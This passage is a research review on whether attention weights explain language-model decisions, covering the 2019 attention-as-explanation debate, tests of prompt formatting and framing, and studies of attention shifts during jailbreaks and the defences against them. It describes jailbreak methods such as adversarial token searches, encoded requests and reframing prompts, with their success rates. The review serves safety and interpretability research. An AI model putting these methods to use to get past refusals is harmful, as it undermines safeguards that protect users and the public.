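They tested whether attention agreed with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on the hockey and baseball posts to 0.47 on the diabetes records, and between attention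 and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. On every dataset but one, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth for importance, and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between the other two measures. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The weak agreement therefore seems to come largely from the BiLSTM, whose vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours.

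Their second set of tests kept the vectors fixed and changed the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. The model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling typically moved that prediction by 0.006. Then they searched for the weights furthest from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for two that have no words in common. For many texts, the distance was close to 0.69. In the film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was 0.01 both times.

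Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. The final layer is linear, so the input to σ is the sum of each word's weight times its score, θ·h. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread information about the reviewer's disappointment across neighbouring words, so that "waste" and "was" both score −5 and "movie" scores −1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively, give a total of −4.6 and a probability of 0.01. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "was" gives the same total.

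The diabetes records were an exception. When the model detected diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere changed the prediction, probably because the evidence was in a few terms. Attention weights are harder to replace without changing the prediction when the evidence is so concentrated.

### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They examined only whether attention weights identify the most important inputs to the attention layer itself, not the important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating.

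Removing the most attended item usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights help explain a model's decision. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's. In models that use attention to combine sentences, neither removal changed the model's decision on 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset.

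An unchanged decision is weak evidence against attention, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items in order of importance until the decision changed, and compared how many removals different orderings needed. A good ordering should need few. Attention usually did better than a random order but worse than the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder that mixes words, the texts for which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Both orderings were tested on the same texts, so redundancy can't explain the difference.

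The comparison favours gradients in one respect. Gradients measure an item's effect on the chosen class, whereas an item can get a large attention weight because it is evidence for a different class. Serrano and Smith note that their tests don't cover this broader kind of importance.

They also varied how much the model mixes words before the attention layer. With recurrent encoders, the decision often didn't change until they had removed a very large part of the text. It changed much sooner with encoders that combine only nearby words, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide to the decision as gradients, or better. This matches the improvement Jain and Wallace found with their word-by-word encoder.

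### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but not the argument from replaced weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, so it would not have produced the weights that someone inserts by hand. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, and the model reduces their 179 weights to a single number, so a search is likely to find many combinations that give the same result, especially if it starts afresh for every review.

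They proposed four tests and ran them on yes-or-no classification tasks from the earlier study. The first test retrains the model with equal attention weights on all words. If accuracy hardly falls, the model didn't need attention, and in their words "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both. These included the hockey and baseball posts, on which Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

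The second test measures how much attention weights vary by chance, by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short film-review extracts, the weights were similar each time. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding different weights that give the same prediction is less remarkable for those patients.

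For the third test, they fixed the BiLSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help that model. The fourth test was a fairer version of the search for alternative weights. They trained a complete second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions on all texts while making its attention as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores for all but the second test.

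| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
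| Word-by-word model, weights from the first BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the second BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word model did better with the first BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so those weights evidently reflect something about which words matter. The second BiLSTM's weights worked poorly in the word-by-word model on three of the four tasks. But on IMDB the second BiLSTM classified reviews as well as the first, even though their weights diverged by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. The likely reason is again mixing. When a BiLSTM puts its weight on an uninformative word, that word's vector can still contain the reviewer's opinion, whereas in the word-by-word model the vector represents only the word.

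Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace less about the data than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that models with different attention and similar predictions exist for some tasks, but that Jain and Wallace's search had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be changed. Whether attention explains a decision depends on the standard. If a plausible explanation is enough, several can coexist, and only human judges can say how plausible each one is. If the aim is to find the one true link between input and output, Wiegreffe and Pinter's own results are a reason for caution.

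### Attention and information

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later used information theory to defend attention weights as explanations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* tests whether the vectors with the most attention also contain the most information about the output. They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked the word vectors in each text by attention, then pooled vectors of the same rank across the dataset. They clustered the vectors in each pool and calculated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the model's output.

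If attention tracks information, the first pool should be the most informative and the rest should follow in order. The average rank correlation was 0.80 for additive attention, which scores vectors with a small neural network, but only 0.45 for a version of the dot-product attention that transformers use. BiLSTMs with additive attention reached 0.92. The dot-product result is only weak evidence about transformers, because the classification tasks had no query and Wen and colleagues had to use fixed learned parameters instead. They also found that attention weights are no longer a useful guide when they are nearly equal.

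Because the method compares averages over a whole dataset, it can show that highly attended vectors tend to be informative, but not that a weight explains any one decision. And because these vectors are inside the network, the method doesn't trace their information back to words, a limitation Wen and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained models to attend differently, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done, the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be consistent with the information being available at many positions, so that quite different weights can all favor informative vectors.

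Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes two further objections to the early tests. First, agreement with another measure is a poor criterion because it assumes the other measure is nearly right, and many such measures agree little with each other. Second, the 2019 papers covered too narrow a range of tasks, and attention may explain more in others. Chaszczewicz considers the debate unresolved and concludes that no method of this kind has a guarantee that holds for every task.

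### From one attention layer to a deep transformer

The 2019 classifiers passed all their information about a text through one final attention layer before making a decision. A chatbot has dozens of attention layers with other processing in between, so some of the arguments are weaker for chatbots and others are stronger.

The mixing problem gets worse with depth because every transformer layer mixes the tokens' vectors again. The weights refer to the tokens themselves only in the first layer, which is the furthest from the decision.

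The replacement test is hard to interpret when a model has many heads. Shuffling the weights of one head out of 1,024 would probably change the output little, whatever that head does, and shuffling the weights of all 1,024 would probably produce nonsense. The choice of heads also matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Heads that concentrated on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while others with lower weights were essential for handling rare words.

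A transformer head also transforms each vector before copying it, so a token with a large weight can contribute almost nothing, as with attention sinks. In the film review example, a single linear layer followed attention, so each word's part in the decision was exactly its weight times its score. A transformer's decision can't be broken down this way, because MLPs and further attention layers process the head's output.

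Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection applies to transformers too. A chatbot computes its attention weights from the prompt, through queries and keys, so an alternative set of weights is relevant to an attack only if some prompt could produce it. Their point about reducing 179 weights to a single number also applies, because refusing or complying is close to a yes-or-no outcome and many internal patterns could lead to either one. Two jailbreaks could therefore succeed on the same model with quite different patterns of attention.

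### Tests on large language models

The best recent evidence that attention weights can explain a model's decision comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who learned a coefficient for each attention head. They tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. To set the coefficients, they hid random parts of each of 2,000 training examples 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. Coefficients learned from a general dataset predicted the effects of hiding passages in new texts about as well as coefficients fitted to the task.

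In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, based on a report of an American football game. Its answer mentioned field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 had put most of its attention on those three distances, while other heads attended to unrelated words. A plain average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

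The method meets the first condition in the definition of faithfulness because its scores predict the effects of interventions. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide text by blocking all attention to it, so the scores predict the effect of removing attention. They also measure attention from the tokens of a finished response, so the method can show which parts of a prompt a reply depended on but does not forecast whether the reply will be a refusal.

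Other researchers have tested attention without first fitting it to the effects of removals. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradients in seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, on four English classification tasks. For each method, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how well these preserved the model's prediction compared with 50 random selections of the same size. A method performs at chance if it beats half of the random selections. When they deleted the remaining tokens, attention did worse than chance in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and gradients did worse than chance in 14. Gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. These results weaken the 2019 case against attention, which rested partly on its disagreement with gradients.

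But the results depended on how they removed text. In another version, they replaced the remaining tokens with words from other texts instead of deleting them. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate in Llama 3.2 dropped from 86.4%, clearly better than chance, to 42.6%, worse than chance. In Qwen 2.5 it stayed at about 77%. Changing the method moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations. In three models, they also found no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness, measured by its win rate, and its plausibility, measured by its overlap with the words that people had marked as important.

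Even with a single method of removing words, the results can depend on what researchers measure. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that some common tests favour explanations with high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. Their corrected test keeps the same expected amount of text for every explanation method. They applied it to last-layer attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When they kept the words with high attention, the output stayed closer to the original than with random scores, averaging 0.49 against 0.43 in one model and 0.46 against 0.37 in the other. When they removed those words, attention did about as well as random scores, with 0.77 against 0.78 and 0.51 against 0.50. The attended words may contain useful evidence that also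 appears in the rest of the text.

The most direct evidence against using attention weights as explanations comes from changing the weights inside a running model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) studied articles, prepositions and punctuation, the last of which is part of a prompt's layout. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to these tokens' scores before the softmax in every head, which increased the attention on them by 16% to 24% at the highest setting. If this attention helped the models use earlier text, increasing it should have helped further. The increase made no significant difference in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2. OPT-1.3B improved over short distances and got worse over longer ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse, but they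 ran that test only twice.

Inserting commas between clauses helped GPT-2 and OPT compared with inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information that collects in their vectors, not how much attention they receive. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the random words went into random positions.

Their experiment has other limits. The models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and no chat training, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away. Raising the scores in every head at once could also miss or cancel out the effect of a few important heads. One of their main comparisons is also evidence against their claim that the rate at which attention declines with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B retains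 18% of its short-range attention and finds the right name in 84% of trials, while the smaller LLaMA retains 10% and finds it in 58.5%.

Given these results, a large raw or average weight on a segment is not enough to conclude that the model's decision depended on it.

### Predicting without explaining, and the reverse

A measure of attention can predict an attack's success without explaining it. Suppose people send a bookshop's chatbot 50 long and 50 short fairy tales that ask for the ending of a detective novel. Thirty of the long tales succeed, because they contain more details that help the chatbot identify the book, and 10 of the short ones do. The extra text also dilutes attention, so the question receives 0.05 of the attention in the long tales and 0.20 in the short ones.

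A low share now predicts success, with an AUROC of 0.71. But if someone raised the share in the long tales to 0.20 without changing anything else, the same 30 attacks would still work, because the chatbot would still have the details. The share would help predict success as long as new attacks resembled these, but it would fail on a short fairy tale packed with details or a long one full of descriptions of the weather.

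Conversely, a pathway can be necessary for a decision even though the average weights don't reveal it. Suppose a chatbot has 1,024 heads, and when someone asks for an ending, a single head carries that information from the question to the last position of the prompt. Blocking that head makes the chatbot give the ending away. The head's weight on the question is 0.60 when the question is asked plainly and 0.10 in a fairy tale that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending. If nothing else changes, the average over all heads falls by only 0.0005, far less than it would vary between two harmless prompts.

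Looking at each head separately would reveal this change. It would not help if the fairy tale left the head's weight at 0.60 but changed what the head copies, for instance because earlier layers had represented the question as part of a story. The attention weights would then be the same in the refusal and the successful attack, even though the refusal depended on that head.

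## Behavioural tests of formatting and framing

Behavioural tests measure how large the effects of formatting are, which is useful to know before asking whether attention explains them. The simplest test is to change a prompt's form, keep its content the same and compare the answers. This needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on commercial chatbots as well as open models. It is difficult to change the form without also changing the content, so some of the most striking results are open to doubt.

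### Two additions to a harmful request

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests from a standard test set, varying the text around the requests. One addition was an alignment prompt, a system message that tells the model to be careful and harmless. The other was a directive about how the answer should begin, which they call an "instruction template", though it is unrelated to the chat template. A separate model rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as successful attacks.

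Their main results are for an attack that disguises the request by encoding it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | With alignment prompt | Without it | With answer-opening directive | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.1 | 31.2 | 23.1 | under 1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zephyr DPO | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.7 | under 1 |
| Zephyr SFT | 96.2 | 92.9 | 96.2 | 0 |
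| Vicuna | no data | no data | 8.3 | 0 |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 8.3 | 16.5 | 8.3 | under 1 |
| Mistral-CAI | 84.8 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 0 |

The alignment prompt made a statistically significant difference in four of the six models with data. It reduced attack success in three of them and slightly increased it in the fourth, Zephyr SFT. The directive made a significant difference in all seven models. The success rates of zero probably exaggerate the directive's effect on refusals, because a small model that fails to decode a request can't give a harmful answer even if it wouldn't have refused.

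With other attacks, the directive did not always help the attacker. When the attack was a string of added tokens, the directive raised the success rate from 54% to 95% in Zephyr SFT but lowered it from 33% to 19% in Zephyr DPO. Zephyr SFT was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and Zephyr DPO is the same model after further training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The directive also includes a stock phrase for declining, which Zephyr DPO may use more often.

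In the supplementary figures for the alignment prompt, two different attacks have identical results in five models, down to the p-values, which suggests a copying error. But Machado and colleagues' main conclusion that a success rate from a single prompt configuration can be a misleading measure of a model's safety doesn't depend on these figures. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) makes the same argument about refusals, which can look stable on one prompt and change after a minimal rephrasing.

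### Removing the chat template

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *ChatBug* that eight models had weaknesses tied to chat templates. Later results suggest that a template's effect on safety varies between models. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), applying the chat template lowered attack success in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raised it in Qwen3-4B.

Removing a template can also break the model's output, which makes success rates hard to interpret. In one experiment in *ASCII Attack* (2026), 77% of responses were degenerate text without the template, compared with 0.3% with it. Models used as safety judges rated much of this text as unsafe. A cruder method counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it counts degenerate text even though that text contains no harmful answer. This method gave a template effect of 52.5 percentage points,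 at least three times what any judge found. *ASCII Attack* therefore draws no conclusion about the template's effect on attack success.

### Layout and output format in ordinary tasks

Scoring causes similar problems in tests of accuracy. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested models on benchmark questions in different layouts and found that the layout had little effect on Qwen-2.5-72B's results but a large effect on Phi-4's. When the layout required JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with a code block marker. The scoring software could parse only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's measured accuracy was 0.7%. Many of the answers that got no credit may have been correct.

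*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through software that blocks any token that would break the format. On maths problems, asking reduced three models' accuracy little or not at all, while enforcement reduced it by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from restricting the output rather than from how the models processed the directive. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown with plain text in five models and found that layout alone also made little difference. Only one model showed a clear difference, following up to 4.8 percentage points more instructions when the prompt was in plain text.

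In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a prompt are most fragile. They divided prompts into a role, a main directive, additional information, an output format and examples, then changed one part at a time by inserting symbols, swapping in synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or removing the whole part. They count a wrong or poor answer as a successful attack, so their success rates don't measure harmful content.

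Damaging the main directive caused the most failures, followed by damaging the additional information. For GPT-4o on biomedical questions, the failure rate averaged over the five kinds of damage was 59% for the directive, 47% for additional information and 46% for the output format. The control, which left all the meaningful parts intact, also had a 46% failure rate, so damaging the output format made no difference on average. Control failure rates ranged from about 40% to 84% across models and tasks, so only the excess over the control is informative.

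An output-format directive can have little effect on accuracy, but in experiments by Machado and colleagues, a different output-format directive changed attack success by 40 points or more in some models. A ranking of prompt components by their effect on accuracy therefore may not hold for refusals.

### Passages that should not matter

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models 24 everyday choices between a more and a less cautious option, such as whether to get a second proofread before publishing. In some trials, an earlier message described failures or successes at other organisations. Compared with trials without such a message, the models chose the less cautious option 25 percentage points less often after accounts of failure and 25 points more often after accounts of success.

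The prompts came in six formats, combining three instruction conditions with two letter styles. An instruction to answer only with the option's letter was left out, placed at the end of the question, or placed in the system or developer message, which has higher priority. The option letters appeared with or without brackets. For the five open models, the table gives the change in how often they chose the less cautious option, in percentage points, averaged over the two letter styles.

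| Place of the answer-only instruction | After accounts of failure | After accounts of success |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | −9.3 | +18.1 |
| End of the question | −20.2 | +22.5 |
| System or developer message | −12.7 | +24.1 |

Moving the instruction from the question to the higher-priority message reduced the shift towards caution by about 7.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 10.1), but it did not reduce the shift after accounts of success. The move gave the instruction a different role and, at the same time, put it further from the answer and before the passage instead of after it. Results also varied between models, and the average response of Google's Gemma to accounts of failure reversed direction between some formats.

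A smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean that the passage has less influence, because each shift is measured against choices made without a passage, and those can change too. When Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu added a reminder to evaluate outside information critically, the shift after accounts of failure fell from 14.1 to 8.9 points. The models' choices after those accounts became 3.2 points more cautious, but the shift shrank because their choices without a passage became 8.5 points more cautious.

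### Two wordings of a vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found the largest framing effect. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die if B gets less than 50%. In the second, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. With 20 trials per model, the models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

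Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, but each leaves out some outcomes:

| Choice and result | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A, A wins | Survive | Not stated |
| Choose A, B wins | Survive | Survive |
| Choose B, A wins | Die | Die |
| Choose B, B wins | Not stated | Survive |
| Choose A, exact tie | Survive | Not stated |
| Choose B, exact tie | Not stated | Not stated |

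Most readers would infer the same missing outcomes, which would make the two wordings equivalent except perhaps in a tie. But only the second wording states that a majority for B saves everyone, which is the main reason to choose B. The 64.5-point difference therefore combines the effect of framing with the effect of stating that reason. Adding the missing outcomes to both wordings would separate the two effects.

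The effect also varied by developer. The three Mistral models went from answering B 0% of the time to 100%, while the three DeepSeek models went from 25% to 35%, not a significant change. The sampling settings allowed little randomness, so each model's 20 answers are largely repeats, and the evidence for each wording is closer to 82 observations than to 1,640.

Gain and loss framings are more clearly equivalent, because a 90% chance of success is by definition a 10% chance of failure. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between such descriptions changed the category of recommendation in 22% to 63% of cases, depending on which of the seven models was tested. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read up to four extra pieces of information before deciding. The framing effect became negligible in only 2 of 18 combinations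 of model and reading limit, persisted in 10 and was unclear in 6. However, the paper cites a recent finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

### Emotional stories under fixed rules

Some other kinds of framing have almost no effect. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked eight models to decide loan applications, grade appeals and emergency triage cases under explicit rules. In one case, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. The prompt also contained either an emotional account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, for example about a botanical garden. Across all cases, emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4).

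When Chun and Elkins changed a relevant fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the correct new decision 82% of the time, so they weren't just giving fixed answers. The stories had a negligible effect even when the models weren't told to ignore them. However, seven of the eight models obeyed a direct instruction to approve regardless of the rules, so resistance to emotional stories doesn't imply resistance to prompt injection.

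Irrelevant text can change a model's decision even when the rules are clear. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu also asked models to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as the packaging, raised the average probability of a wrong choice from 9% to 20%. The 9% is for prompts with no reviews, whereas Chun and Elkins compared two passages of similar length, so this increase does not necessarily contradict their results for emotional stories. The tone of the reviews also mattered little. Praising the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points, and criticising it raised that probability by 17. Both sets of results are compatible with models reacting much more to which option a text mentions than to its emotional tone.

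### From behaviour to attention

None of these experiments measured attention. Any effect of a passage or directive on the answer has to pass through attention somewhere, but outputs alone can't show whether the attention weights changed. The 7.5-point difference from moving the answer-only instruction could come from lower attention weights on the accounts of failure, or only from a change in what the heads copied or what the MLPs did.

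A model can attend to a passage even when the passage does not change its decision. Chun and Elkins required models to list the material they had disregarded. Emotional details were listed in 54% of replies to prompts with emotional stories, compared with 5% for neutral passages. Attention must have carried those details from the story to the reply, yet the decisions stayed the same.

The two Zephyr models also make attacks harder to predict from attention. If both gave the answer-opening directive the same large share of attention, that share would accompany a higher success rate in one model and a lower one in the other in the attack with added tokens. A rule fitted to the first model would therefore give misleading predictions for the second.

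## Attention shifts observed during successful jailbreaks

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether attention shifts when an adversarial prompt works. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provided some early visualisations of this. The study altered the instructions for ordinary tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, by adding typos or irrelevant sentences or by swapping in synonyms. These prompts were adversarial only in the sense that they caused mistakes. Colour-coded maps of the mistakes showed the model's focus shifting away from the words that mattered. In one example, a typo in the instruction drew it away from the word "awful". Zhu and colleagues concluded that adversarial wording diverts attention from the text to be classified.

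The maps show how sensitive the output is to each word rather than the word's attention weight. One kind is based on gradients and the other on deleting each word in turn. Both rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, so one word's score can fall just because another's has risen. In all the main examples, the damaged instruction led to a wrong answer. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues show the reverse, where a meaningless added sentence sharpened the focus on the relevant words and the model corrected its answer.

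*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) maps real attention weights for only one sentiment example, in which the adversarial words had the largest weights. Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Feint and Attack* that, on two Llama 2 models, attack methods with higher success rates generally left less attention on a request's sensitive words.

### Attention slipping

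Hu and colleagues studied how attention changes during an attack. They attacked four open models (Gemma2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) using 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. Their main attack was the automated search for 60 added tokens, which they ran for 2,000 steps. They calculated the request's attention rate in every head before and after the search.

The rate fell in all four models. In Gemma2-9B the median dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.3, so by the end a typical head gave the request less than a third of its usual attention. Hu and colleagues call this attention slipping. They argue that jailbreaks succeed because the request no longer gets enough attention to trigger the model's safety training.

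To find out whether other attacks have the same effect, Hu and colleagues needed a series of prompts that leads from failure to success. An automated search produces such a series as it runs, but many other attacks don't leave a clear one, so the researchers worked backwards from the finished attack. They left the harmful request intact and replaced randomly chosen surrounding tokens with "x". They did this for 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 0% of the surrounding tokens, and measured the attention rate and the attack success rate each time.

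Hu and colleagues masked different proportions of the attack text surrounding a request. If a question about a detective novel's murderer were hidden in a fairy tale, for example, 100% masking would replace all the tale's words with x's and leave only the question readable. At 50%, half the words would return, and at 0% the tale would be complete. They tested searched tokens, prompts that reframe the request, and prompts that put invented conversations before it. As they restored more of the attack, success rose and the attention rate fell.

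This path is artificial, since a fairy tale with half its words masked doesn't resemble an early draft. The x's keep the prompt's length roughly constant, but they aren't a neutral substitute for text. Heads may attend little to a repeated letter, in which case restoring words of any kind would draw attention away from the request. Hu and colleagues did not mask and restore a harmless tale in the same steps, which would show how much of the fall in attention to the request is due to the attack.

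Hu and colleagues also tested two existing defences. Token Highlighter looks for the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak's success and shrinks the vectors that represent them. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters part of each one and combines the model's replies. When they made either defence stronger, the searched tokens succeeded less often and the attention rate rose.

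A separate comparison used only prompts that had succeeded against undefended models. On average, 48% still succeeded against Token Highlighter and 29% against SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM also worsened answers to ordinary prompts. An automated judge preferred the models' answers to those of an older reference model 83% of the time without a defense and 66% of the time with SmoothLLM. Some of SmoothLLM's protection may therefore come from making all prompts harder for the model to understand.

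The masking and the defences both damage the attack's own tokens. Damaged tokens could stop working and also attract less attention, without the loss of attention causing the failure. In the masking experiment, the number of x's would also have predicted failure well. To test whether attention is the cause, researchers have to change the attention weights themselves, which Hu and colleagues tried to do with their own defence, Attention Sharpening.

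### How much of the fall is dilution?

The number of added tokens was fixed, so length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3, but dilution by tokens with higher scores still could.

The dilution formula gives an idea of the size of this effect if we assume that the original prompt's tokens keep their scores. A rate of 0.8 then means that the added tokens' exponentiated scores sum to a quarter of the original prompt's total, and a rate of 0.3 means that they sum to 2.3 times that total, which is about a ninefold increase. On this assumption, the rate falls only because the added tokens' total grows. The same fall could also occur if the added tokens altered the query at the last position and so lowered the request's own scores.

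In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B Chat three times: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They examined eight attention heads that contribute strongly to refusal. Compared with the random suffix, the adversarial one shifted these heads' attention from the request to the suffix and sharply reduced their contribution to refusal. Because the two suffixes were equally long, length can't explain the difference. However, Arditi and colleagues tested only one model and one adversarial suffix.

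Some attacks may also work partly through dilution. *LongGuard* (2026) examines six safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe, and attributes their failures on long texts to dilution. As harmless text accumulated around an unsafe passage, the passage received less attention from the position where the classifier makes its decision. When the unsafe text was repeated as the input grew, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so length alone did not cause the drop. If chatbots behave similarly, correcting the attention rate for dilution could remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

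### Pooling the heads

The median covers all 672 of Gemma2-9B's heads, so the rates of eight heads like those in Qwen could rise or fall without noticeably changing it. Hu and colleagues show the rates of individual heads in Gemma2-9B at the start and end of an attack, but they did not test which of those heads affect refusal.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that switching off some attention heads made attacks succeed more often, while switching off others made them succeed less often. The first kind apparently helps the model refuse, and the second helps it continue a text. If both kinds lose attention to the request, the model could become more or less likely to refuse. The median would fall by the same amount whether the loss was mainly in heads that support refusal or in heads that help the model carry out the request.

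### Comparing successes with failures

A drop in attention during an attack doesn't show that attention distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. In a later experiment with nearly the same settings, Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 63% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B but only 11% to Llama 3.1 8B, even though the attention rate had dropped substantially in both models. Most of the attacks on Llama therefore probably failed despite the drop in attention.

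In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that when adversarial tokens came before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, even in successful attacks.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar pattern with their dominance score, which measures how much of a layer's attention output comes from a given segment. Among 350 adversarial suffixes tested on Gemma2-2B, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance in layer 20, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The relationship persisted when they used only prompts that the model had refused. Since a strong suffix tends to dominate the attention output even when it fails, dominance indicates how well a suffix works in general but may not show whether a particular attempt will succeed.

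*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that attention to the harmful words in the prompt was lower in 42 successful jailbreak attempts than in 58 failed ones.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They inserted three learned vectors into the system part of the prompt as a fixed measuring point and recorded how much selected heads attended to them from the last position. They trained a classifier on these attention values to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Its output is a harmfulness score, not a measure of attention to the request. For the main test, they wrote each of 100 harmful requests both plainly and inside a jailbreak framing, and generated the replies without the extra vectors.

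Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 5 of the plain requests and 27 of the framed ones. Among the framed requests, the score's AUROC for success was 0.22, meaning that a successful attack looked more harmful than a failed one in only 22% of pairs. Successful attacks usually looked less harmful, which is broadly what one would expect from attention slipping. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.78.

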